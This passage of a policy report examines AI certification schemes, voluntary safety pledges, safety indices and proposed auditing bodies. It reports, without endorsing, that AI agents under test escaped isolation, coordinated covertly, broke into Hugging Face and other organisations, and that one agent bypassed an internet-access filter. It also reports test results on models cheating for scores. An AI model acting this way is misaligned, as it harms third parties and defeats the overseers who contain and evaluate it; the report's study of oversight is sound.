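ISO/IEC (2025) forbid a certifier to advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or to carry out their internal audits, even under another name. The certifier must also hold insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to the client's turnover, which could mean a lot of cover for a client as large as OpenAI. That could give an insurer a reason to care how well the certifier works, as the insurers behind UL did. The incentive is much weaker, though, because the insurance covers only damage from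 a client's breach of the standard's organisational duties, not harm done by its products.

An auditor needs at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, including one year with AI systems, and 24 hours of training. A team leader must normally have taken part in three audits of AI management systems, but until 2027 three information-security audits are enough. The standard calls for the team as a whole to be competent for whatever the certificate covers, and a certifier could bring in specialists to achieve this. But a team could meet the minimum requirements even if nobody on it had ever tried to contain a model that is good at hacking.

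National accreditors then check the certifiers. In NABCB's checklist, the certifier notes beside each rule which of its documents covers it, and an assessor marks the answer yes or no. Besides reviewing this paperwork, accreditors watch audits in progress. They repeat the accreditation process every year, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*. Britain's accreditor, UKAS, accredited its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, the British Standards Institution, only in January 2026.

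These rules deal with certifiers that advise their clients, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier, as under the court's rules in Gujarat. Nobody has shown that AI certifiers report false passes as the auditors there did. But ISO/IEC 42006 does not provide for assigning certifiers at random or for unannounced repeat audits by a second team, so a false pass would be hard to discover.

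Refusals are just as hard to see. Certifiers must publish their procedures for refusing, suspending and withdrawing certificates, but not individual cases. They must tell anyone who asks whether a particular certificate is valid, although a client can have that information restricted in exceptional cases, such as for security reasons. Applicants must disclose whether they used a consultant, but the required information does not include earlier refusals. A developer that fails with one certifier could therefore try another without buyers knowing, which is when shopping for a favourable verdict does the most harm.

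Certifiers do not have to publish lists of their clients. Some do, but anyone who wanted a total would have to combine the records of many separate certifiers, and CEPA's article does not give a total. Without dated lists like those the Internet Archive kept for TRUSTe, outsiders cannot test whether later certificate holders are worse than earlier ones.

### Who holds it, and for what

The companies give very different amounts of detail about their certificates. Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate without giving the scope, and refers readers to the certificate itself on its trust portal. Anthropic's support article about its commercial products lists the certificate among the company's credentials and sends readers with questions about consumer products elsewhere. OpenAI's fullest statement is in its *Security & privacy*. Microsoft (2025) named the certifier and accreditor for its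 Copilot certificate. Microsoft has also announced a certificate for its Azure cloud service.

| Company | What the certificate covers | Certifier (and accreditor) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its AI management system; listed with its commercial products | Schellman (ANSI National Accreditation Board) |
| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models, with OpenAI as "AI producer and AI provider" | OpenAI's page names none |
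| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat | Mastermind (International Accreditation Service) |
| Microsoft | Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot | Not given here |
| AWS and Google | Parts of their AI operations, according to CEPA | Not given by CEPA |

Microsoft's certificates cover named products, so customers can check whether the product they buy is in scope. Copilot is listed, but some other Microsoft AI products are not. Azure AI Foundry Models is a catalogue that includes models from other developers, and a certificate for how Microsoft runs the catalogue does not cover how those developers trained their models.

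OpenAI's scope is the broadest in the table. Schellman, a large American certifier, describes an AI producer as an organisation that designs, develops, tests and deploys products or services using AI, and gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. A scope that includes this role should cover how OpenAI builds and tests its models.

A buyer would have trouble confirming OpenAI's claim to hold ISO/IEC 42001 certification. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which business products fall under three other audit programmes but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists four ISO standards for security and privacy, but not this one. OpenAI may not have updated every page, and CEPA counts it as a holder. Still, the claim rests on one sentence and a badge, with no certifier's name or date.

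OpenAI's sentence appears under the heading "Our accreditations", although it describes a certificate. The same list includes STAR Level 1, a listing in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry of security information. OpenAI writes that the alliance's registry has "evaluated" its products, but the badge below reads "Self-Assessment". That label is accurate, but the badge is in a row with four others that represent outside audits, and a hurried buyer might not notice the difference.

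Other holders also advertise the certificate as more than a document about procedures. In its headline, Anthropic called it certification "for responsible AI", and the company hoped it would further assure the public of its "strong commitment to AI safety". The text below the headline more exactly describes a framework for identifying and reducing risks. Vaiti (2025), in *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001*, announced a second badge that combines the ISO certificate with disclosures to the Cloud Security Alliance. Much of one audit's findings can therefore support two badges. Oracle, another holder, points out that it actively helped develop the standard.

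ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to state that it gives no permission to label products, processes or services. This helps buyers who read the certificate, but most people will see only the badge.

### AI agents and AI products

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as sending emails or running code with little supervision. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that also arranges insurance for agents, created it. Outside assessors evaluate applicants, presumably at the applicants' expense. SecurityBrief UK reports that holders listed in the Cloud Security Alliance's registry can now add an "AI Agent Trustmark" to their entry. A registry of this type records successes but not failures, since a company that failed the assessment would have nothing to add. The report does not include the number of companies that have passed.

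Insurance could help keep AIUC-1 strict, as it did for UL, but only if the insurer bears a good part of the losses itself and uses what it learns from claims to revise the standard. A young company that needs customers also has a reason to keep entry requirements modest.

UL Solutions, which certifies household products such as toasters, now also certifies AI-based products under UL 3115, a set of safety requirements. These cover areas including robustness, risk management, data collection, record-keeping and product oversight. UL Solutions' *Service Terms* (2026) give the company the right to decide which requirements apply and to write new ones if none exist for a product. A certificate lasts three years, and the customer pays for the assessment and each yearly surveillance check.

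A UL customer must allow unannounced inspections, tell UL whenever the product changes, and report promptly if it learns that the product could seriously endanger users. An unreported change makes the certificate invalid. UL can also revise its requirements while a certificate is in force and set a date by which the customer must stop using that certificate. UL could therefore tighten a standard once most products meet it, as Energy Star did with dishwashers. Reporting every change is easy for a toaster maker, but a company that adjusts a chatbot every week would have to notify UL every week, and UL would have to decide each time whether to reassess it.

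UL's terms do not require it to publish refusals or withdrawals, and they cap its liability at the fees the customer paid. They also forbid customers to suggest in advertising that UL is "endorsing or certifying the Product". This restriction is strange because UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services* markets the same service as certification and shows a "UL AI Mark". UL presumably wants to limit what it appears to promise, but a shopper who sees UL on an AI product will probably assume that it passed tests similar to those for household appliances.

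Nemko Digital's *AI Trust Mark* covers products with AI built into them. Nemko, a Norwegian testing company, wrote the criteria and checks applicants itself. The criteria largely follow the headings of the European Union's AI Act. Certification takes 4 to 12 weeks, depending on risk. A certificate is valid for two years, with a short check after one. Nemko does not say on its page how many products have the mark or whether it publishes refusals.

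Nemko tells buyers on its web page that its mark shows a product meets "the highest standards of safety, transparency, and ethical operation". Further down the page, it explains that it mainly evaluates the development process and doesn't yet test models for accuracy or bias. A company could therefore earn the mark with a careful written plan for finding bias, even if its product is still biased. Nemko deserves credit for disclosing this limit, but companies that advertise the mark have little reason to mention it.

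### Health care and Singapore

The Coalition for Health AI, an American industry group, once promoted a nationwide network of laboratories to test medical AI. Fierce Healthcare reports that by the end of 2025 the network was no longer planned and other organisations had announced their own programmes.

URAC, which has accredited American health organisations for 35 years, opened an AI programme in September 2025 with one track for developers and one for users such as hospitals. (URAC calls this accreditation, but this report would call it certification.) Nearly 30 organisations advised on the requirements. About 10 applicants had signed contracts by the end of the year. URAC's president, Shawn Griffin, said that it looks at the quality of an organisation's programme, "not the commas or the coding in the tool".

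Griffin also explained that such schemes start slowly because organisations rarely seek a mark that regulators don't require, and regulators rarely require a mark that few organisations hold. More than 20 American states had asked URAC about the programme. If some of them begin to require it, URAC will have customers who can't easily leave when it tightens its standard, as UL does because of building codes.

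In the same month, the Consumer Technology Association, an American trade group, published a standard for AI that makes health predictions. It doesn't cover generative AI or how developers train their models. Developers declare their own compliance, and the association doesn't know how many use the standard. There is no badge that could mislead buyers, but buyers also have nothing to check. One of the association's older standards, for counting steps on fitness trackers, became stricter because companies complained that it was too easy.

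Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme is meant to show which firms are competent to test AI systems, for instance by trying to trick the systems into breaking their own rules. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit under a government agency, planned to launch it by the third quarter of 2026 (Singapore Economic Development Board, 2026). The foundation argues that companies struggle to find capable testers because nobody has defined what a qualified one is. Developers who use the programme would still hire the tester themselves, but buyers could learn something about a model's behaviour from a recognised tester's report, which they can't from a management-system certificate.

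### The incidents of July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

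On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reports that a malicious software package from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

OpenAI and Anthropic were both advertising ISO/IEC 42001 certification at the time. OpenAI's page described the certification's scope the same way in June as in October. Anthropic had held its certificate for a year and a half.

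It is harder to settle whether the failures fell within scope. OpenAI's certificate covers its "consumer and business AI products and models" and its role as a producer, which includes testing. The July test was in scope if the models tested count as consumer or business models, but an unreleased model might not count. Even if it doesn't, ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifier to make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the company's risk assessment covers connections to anything outside the scope. A test environment from which agents can reach the internet looks like such a connection.

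Anthropic's failures also involved testing, and its 2025 announcement listed "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the key elements the certifier had validated. Without the scope stated on the certificate, this only suggests that the certificate covered the testing involved. One of the three models involved was internal, and it may well fall outside a certificate that Anthropic lists with its commercial products.

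The security certificates matter less here. OpenAI's ISO 27001 certificate for information security covers its service for software developers and versions of ChatGPT for organisations, not its research on hacking. Security standards mostly address the risk of intruders getting in, but in July the company's own agents got out. OpenAI also has a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines whether security controls worked over a set period. The latest report covers a period ending on 30 June 2026, eleven days before the attack.

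The ISO/IEC 42001 auditors may have done their work properly. They could have confirmed that OpenAI had a written procedure for isolating test agents, a person responsible for it and records of reviews, and all of that could have been true in July. The standard doesn't require auditors to put capable agents in the test environment and see whether they escape. The incidents therefore do little to show that the certificates were false, but they are strong evidence that a developer can have a serious failure of control while holding a valid certificate.

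### Whether a certifier acted

The rules gave the certifiers reasons to review the certificates again. Holders must tell their certifier without delay about anything that may affect whether their management system still meets the standard, including major changes to the system. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI was changing its procedures, so the company presumably had to notify its certifier. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires audit teams to be able to trace serious incidents back to the part of the management system that failed. A certifier can carry out a special audit, reduce a certificate's scope, suspend it or withdraw it.

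No such step appears on OpenAI's security page, on its trust portal or in Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), which is dated October 2025 and was still public about a year later. The certifiers may still have acted, because a certifier must keep what it learns about a client confidential, and a special audit that ended without a suspension could leave no public trace. Schellman promises in its *ISO Business Policy* that suspensions will show in its online directory, where anyone can look up Anthropic's status, but complaints about clients stay private unless a court requires disclosure. No certifier is named for OpenAI, so customers have no such directory to search.

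The public response came from others. OpenAI paused some of its training, a Senate inquiry into the breach began in September, and METR's investigators described what the agents had done. Then, on 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. If a certifier had examined OpenAI's controls over the summer, customers would want to know whether it had looked at that filter, but the rules give them no way to find out.

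A company could lose some sales if its AI certificate were suspended, but only the company would normally see a critical audit that did not lead to suspension. INPO's grades are also secret, but the people who see them can impose penalties for bad ones.

### Careful and careless developers

So many of the largest AI developers already hold ISO/IEC 42001 certification that it can hardly separate the careful ones from the careless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six of ten frontier developers are careful and nine of the ten hold the certificate. Even if the one without it is careless, so that lacking the certificate is informative, knowing that a developer holds it raises the chance that the developer is careful only from 60% to 67%.

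Comparing the incidents of holders and non-holders would not settle the question either. Anthropic disclosed its own breaches, and a less careful company might not have discovered them. A count of incidents would then make the company that searches hardest for problems look the most dangerous, as may have happened to members of Responsible Care. An outsider would need to run the same tests on every developer, as SiteAdvisor did on websites.

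A buyer can probably learn more from the certificate when the company is small. A start-up that holds it has at least put someone in charge of AI risk and let an outsider check the records, which many start-ups have not done. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video, told CEPA that standards had given the company a structure for managing AI risks. But CEPA notes that small vendors may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors, so a missing certificate may reflect a small budget as easily as carelessness.

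So far, demand for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates comes mainly from corporate customers who want evidence of an outside review. A standard that the European standards bodies published in July 2026 may take on a legal role. It is meant to help providers of high-risk AI systems comply with the AI Act, and once the European Commission recognises it, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the relevant parts of the law. ISO/IEC 42001 offers no such presumption. CEPA expects companies to adopt both. If they do, regulators will have a direct interest in how strict the European standard is, while the meaning of the ISO certificate will depend on customers asking to see its scope and the audit findings as well as the badge.

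## AI safety pledges as the list of signatories grew

Nobody publishes a full list of ISO/IEC 42001 holders, but the signatories of the AI safety pledges that governments have sought since 2023 are public. Like the early Responsible Care program, these pledges have no certifier. But companies cite their signatures as evidence of good conduct, and the lists have grown, so the pledges give an early indication of what happens when more companies make the same promise about AI safety.

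### Who signed, and when

| Pledge | Date | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| White House Voluntary Commitments | July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| | September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| | July 2024 | Apple |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu AI |
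| | Later | 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | August 2025 | About two dozen, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI; xAI signed one chapter |

The White House pledge has eight parts. Companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities before release, protect model weights (the files that contain a trained model), pay outsiders who find flaws, and label AI-made audio and images. The first seven signatories made these promises only for models more powerful than any yet released. Under that wording, a company like Salesforce would have had to do almost nothing, so the White House changed it for the second group to cover models more powerful than each company's own best one.

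In Seoul, companies promised to publish a safety framework, a policy that explains how they will measure severe risks and what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous.

The EU code is backed by the AI Act, which binds every provider of general-purpose models in the EU, and signing the code is one way to show compliance. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It had signed both earlier pledges, which nobody enforced, so its refusal suggests that enforcement by a regulator deters some members. However, Google and OpenAI faced the same regulator and signed.

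### Thirty questions about the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the pledge's eight promises into 30 yes-or-no criteria taken from its wording. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 signatories on each criterion, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if those documents showed that it had done what it promised. The two researchers agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

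The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The last column of the table, calculated from the companies' totals, shows how the average for the whole list changed as more companies joined.

| Signed | Companies | Their average score | Average of everyone on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% | 56.0% |
| July 2024 | 1 | 13.3% | 53.3% |

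All the scores are for the same date, so the fall in the last column comes entirely from which companies joined. Apple had only five months between signing and scoring, but the first two groups each had more than 15, so lack of time is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

Signing early probably matters less than the table suggests. Six of the first seven signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies that build advanced models, and those six took the top six places. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, as low as any company in the second group. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024. Wang and colleagues think the promises suited the first group's business better. Some later signatories build few models or none, so a promise to guard model weights had little relevance to them.

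The scoring also gave full marks for labelling audio and images to companies that make neither. Without the four labelling criteria, the first group would average 64% and the second 37%, a slightly wider gap.

Every signatory reported what its models can do, which also helps to promote them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information about risks with the government. The paper gives two average scores for protecting model weights, 17% if Palantir gets zero and 23% if it gets full marks. At least ten companies scored zero in both cases.

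Some companies claimed to have done more than the researchers gave them credit for. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing documents about its models, although the promise was to share information beyond what is public. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws, but didn't say whether the programme covered its AI.

Wang and colleagues scored no companies that had refused to sign, so their results can't show whether signing changed anyone's behaviour.

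### The frameworks promised in Seoul

It is easier to check whether a company published a document than whether it protects children. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve companies had published the framework they promised and six had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The paper put IBM and Samsung on neither list. Ten of the original sixteen signatories had kept the promise, as had two of the four that joined later, but four companies are too few to show a trend.

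The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises ("we will") scored higher than loose ones ("we may consider").

| Company | Score | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Amazon | 18% |
| OpenAI | 33% | xAI | 16% |
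| G42 | 24% | Nvidia | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | Magic | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Naver | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | Cohere | 8% |

The two companies that joined later, Nvidia and Magic, scored below the median of 18%, but Naver and Cohere, which signed at the start, scored lowest. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which is a reason to discount G42's third place.

Stelling and colleagues set a deliberately high bar and concede that low scores may be natural for such a young field. It is fairer to compare each company with what its rivals already promise. A company that copied the best provision on every point from its peers would score 54%, three times the median. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, a gap that matters especially for any future certifier.

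### Promises that changed after publication

Two companies rewrote their frameworks during the study. One was xAI, whose February 2025 draft set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities and promised that outsiders would test its safeguards. In July, xAI released Grok 4, whose hacking ability exceeded the draft's thresholds. The final version, in August, dropped the thresholds and replaced the promise of outside testing with a statement that xAI might give outside testers fuller copies of its publications.

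Google DeepMind's second framework defined one danger point as a model that could, for example, double the pace of AI progress seen from 2020 to 2024. The third framework refers only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates. It also allows the company to justify releasing a model because it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If several companies reason this way, each one that loosens its safeguards gives the others a reason to do the same.

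Neither company gave a clear reason for the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether they corrected mistakes or weakened commitments. The companies' practices may not have changed. California's SB 53 now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework. The fines should make companies keep their promises, but may also encourage them to promise less.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

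Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, effective from 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for rewriting the policy. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. For biological weapons, its models passed most quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high. Second, governments had become less interested in safety rules, so the stricter requirements would not become law. Third, a single company could not meet some of those requirements, such as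 security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report Anthropic's further argument that less careful developers could take the lead if it paused alone. The company also argued that it had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger a pause.

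Williams and Freund also show that the old promise was weaker than it looked. The 2023 policy let Anthropic relax its safeguards only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, extended the exception to any competitor about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The broader exception was in a footnote, and many readers still treated the pause as binding, judging the policy by its reputation as buyers do in Edelman's model of slow learning.

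The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke a promise, and that some have concluded that no developer's safety commitments are worth anything. Williams and Freund worry that other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now drop their own commitments to pause without replacing them.

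In the revision, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a list of non-binding safety goals. It will also try to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost is similar. But outside review of the risk reports is required only in narrow circumstances, so Anthropic will mostly be doing what Williams and Freund call "grading its own homework". Williams and Freund were initially negative about the revision but came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a commitment that Anthropic would not have kept.

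Their argument is a reasonable defence of the company, but it does little to defend the value of pledges. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would require a real sacrifice. If a company can rewrite the promise as that point approaches, outsiders learn from it only how the company will act when safety requires little sacrifice. Stelling and colleagues do give Anthropic credit for explaining its change at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done.

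Anthropic has revised the policy three more times since, most recently in May 2026. These revisions evidently did not restore the pause, because a review published that July still urged the company to bring it back.

### The AI Safety Index

That review was the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI and organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, so it isn't neutral about promises to pause. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies. Seven outside experts graded nine companies, and the index reports their average grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

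The table sets these scores beside those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the edition of the previous summer.

| Company | Signed in Seoul | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Grade in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.10 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 1.76 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Yes | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Yes | 0.62 | 0.88 | D- |
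| Alibaba Cloud | No | – | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | Yes | 1.23 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.37 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Yes | – | 0.33 | F |

The average score fell from 1.40 to 1.27 because Alibaba and Mistral were added. Among the seven companies in both editions, the average rose from 1.40 to 1.47, and only xAI got worse. The trend depends on the starting point, however. Compared with the December 2025 edition, four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose. The institute has also changed its indicators between editions, so small changes in score mean little.

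Signing a pledge is a poor predictor of a company's grade. Mistral and xAI signed in Seoul but scored below Alibaba, which did not sign. Mistral and Z.ai had published no framework two years after promising one.

Companies scored lowest on existential safety, meaning plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI that people can no longer control. No company got more than a D+ in the published table, and six got an F. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, had reported similarly poor marks for Meta, DeepSeek and xAI in the December edition.

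The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. Anthropic's score barely moved in the year it dropped its promise to pause, and it still came first. Because the score averages 37 indicators, it can hide the loss of the promise that matters most in an emergency.

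### Weaker companies or weak checks

Scores for a pledge can be low because weaker companies joined or because nobody checked compliance. Both seem to apply to the White House pledge, and the published scores allow a rough estimate of how much each contributed. The 16 signatories fell short of full marks by an average of 47 percentage points, and the first seven by an average of 31. If later signatories had done as well as the first seven, about two-thirds of the shortfall would have remained.

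The rest looks different from the adverse selection at TRUSTe, where dubious websites had the most to gain from a seal. Adobe and Salesforce did not need the White House to vouch for them, and they scored low partly because the promises were written for a different kind of company.

Weak checking explains more of the pledges' shortcomings than the growing number of signatories does. The White House set up no way to monitor the pledges, and companies that ignored them faced no consequences. Outside evaluation alone may not fix this. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that evaluators cannot change companies' behaviour unless somebody can require the companies to fix the problems evaluators find.

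Newcomers also can't directly explain the weakened promises to pause, since all four companies that the Future of Life Institute names were in the first White House group. Newcomers may have contributed indirectly. Anthropic says it can't keep strict safeguards if rivals do without them. That argument gets stronger as the number of capable rivals grows, so growth makes it harder for companies to keep their promises, as in the club model.

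Researchers could separate these effects by scoring each company when it signs and every year afterwards, along with some companies that refused. Stelling and colleagues intend to keep their criteria fixed so that they can track changes. Changing the criteria makes scores harder to compare, as happened with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers disclose. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the index's average fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40 in 2025. But the 2025 edition also added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so part of the fall may not reflect companies becoming more secretive. Signatories of the EU code tended to score slightly higher than other companies, though open companies may have been more willing to sign.

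### What public documents leave out

All of these scores rely mainly on what companies publish, and a company can do more than it publishes. It may keep security details private, for example, because a detailed account of how it guards its models would help thieves. Mistral's F may also understate what the company does. Signatories of the EU code must give the European Commission's AI Office a framework, so Mistral may have given regulators a document that the graders never saw.

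A company can also do less than its published policies promise. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had promised. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks and press reports, on the grounds that companies should control the evidence about themselves. This approach treats companies equally, but it rewards good writing and hides misconduct.

A document may accurately describe a bad process. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could earn full marks for setting a danger threshold even if it is too high to catch anything. They also find that ratings depend on what the rater counts. They rated Meta a point above Google DeepMind, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

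Scores also go out of date quickly. The evidence for the 2026 index ends in early June, so its grades for OpenAI and Anthropic don't reflect the break-ins that both companies disclosed in July. No one has yet had time to score the newest pledge, the White House Accord of September 2026.

Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems. In late 2026, Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a public tracker that runs its own tests on many developers' models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that one test measured how often models cheat to get a good score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Yet two other Google models were the best at resisting hidden instructions planted by attackers. A single grade for Google would not show that its models ranked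 near the bottom on one test and at the top on another. Gray Swan has also developed some of its tests with Nvidia, one of the companies it rates, but it says that it pays for the public evaluations itself and that Nvidia's model was the worst at resisting the hidden instructions.

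## Certifying bodies proposed for AI in 2026

Nobody was responsible for checking the pledges of 2023 and 2024. Several plans from 2026 would give that job to outside auditors, but they differ over who picks the auditor, who pays and what happens to a developer that does badly.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed the oldest design in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would decide what results they want and require AI developers to buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses. Fathom, an American non-profit, promotes a voluntary version and calls the licensed bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs). California enacted part of Fathom's idea in September 2026. That month, news came out that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards body, and six AI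 companies signed an accord with President Trump. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposed a central office that would choose auditors for developers.

The table compares the designs as they stood in early December 2026.

| Design | Who may join | Who sets the standard | Who pays | How often | What failure costs a developer | Is failure public? |
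|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets | Every developer the law covers has to | Government sets results, private regulators choose methods | The developer | Not given here | Penalties from its private regulator | Not given here |
| Fathom's IVOs | Any developer that opts in | Government sets results, IVOs test for them | The developer | Not given here | Its certificate and some protection from lawsuits | Not given here |
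| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Any developer, but none has to | Auditors, using recognised standards | The developer, at market rates | No set interval | Nothing directly, but a court may weigh the audit | No, the report goes to the developer |
| Planned industry body | Undecided | The industry | Mostly the industry | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| White House Accord | Six companies have signed | No common standard reported | Not reported | Not reported | No legal penalty | No duty reported |
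| Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | A federal clearinghouse, for auditors | Developers, through a shared fee | Not given here | Not given here | Not given here |

The last two columns have the fewest firm answers, although the cost and visibility of failure strongly influenced whether earlier marks kept their meaning.

### What California enacted

Fathom sponsored SB 813, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. CIO Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September together with AB 1405, a companion law on AI auditors. The final law offers developers much less than the bill Senator Jerry McNerney introduced.

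The early drafts of *SB 813*, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), let the Attorney General license private bodies for three years at a time to certify AI models and to withdraw certificates from models that fell short. If a certified model later injured someone, a court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

That presumption would have given even a market leader a reason to want the certificate. It would also have rewarded lenient certifiers, because a developer would have had the same protection in court however strict its licensed certifier was. Only the certifiers' fear of losing their licences would have kept standards up.

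The final text, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit that follows a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. (GovBuddy's summary still describes a state AI commission that the legislature removed.) This may encourage stricter audits than the presumption, since a court can examine how thorough the auditor was. A thorough audit should then count for more than a superficial one, if lawyers and juries can tell them apart.

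The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs. It must consider whether an applicant has expert staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free of control by the company it audits. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. An IVO may charge the company it audits a market rate, but the fee may not depend on the result. This rule would not have helped much in Gujarat, where auditors were under pressure because they feared losing next year's business.

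No company has to hire an IVO. The state accredits auditors but sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be and creates no mark for developers. The agency must state on its website that it doesn't endorse any AI system, but neither law limits how a developer may advertise an audit. A developer could truthfully write "assessed by a California-designated verifier", and many customers would probably read that as state approval. Each IVO must report yearly on its methods, governance and funding, but not on how many companies it assessed or how many did badly.

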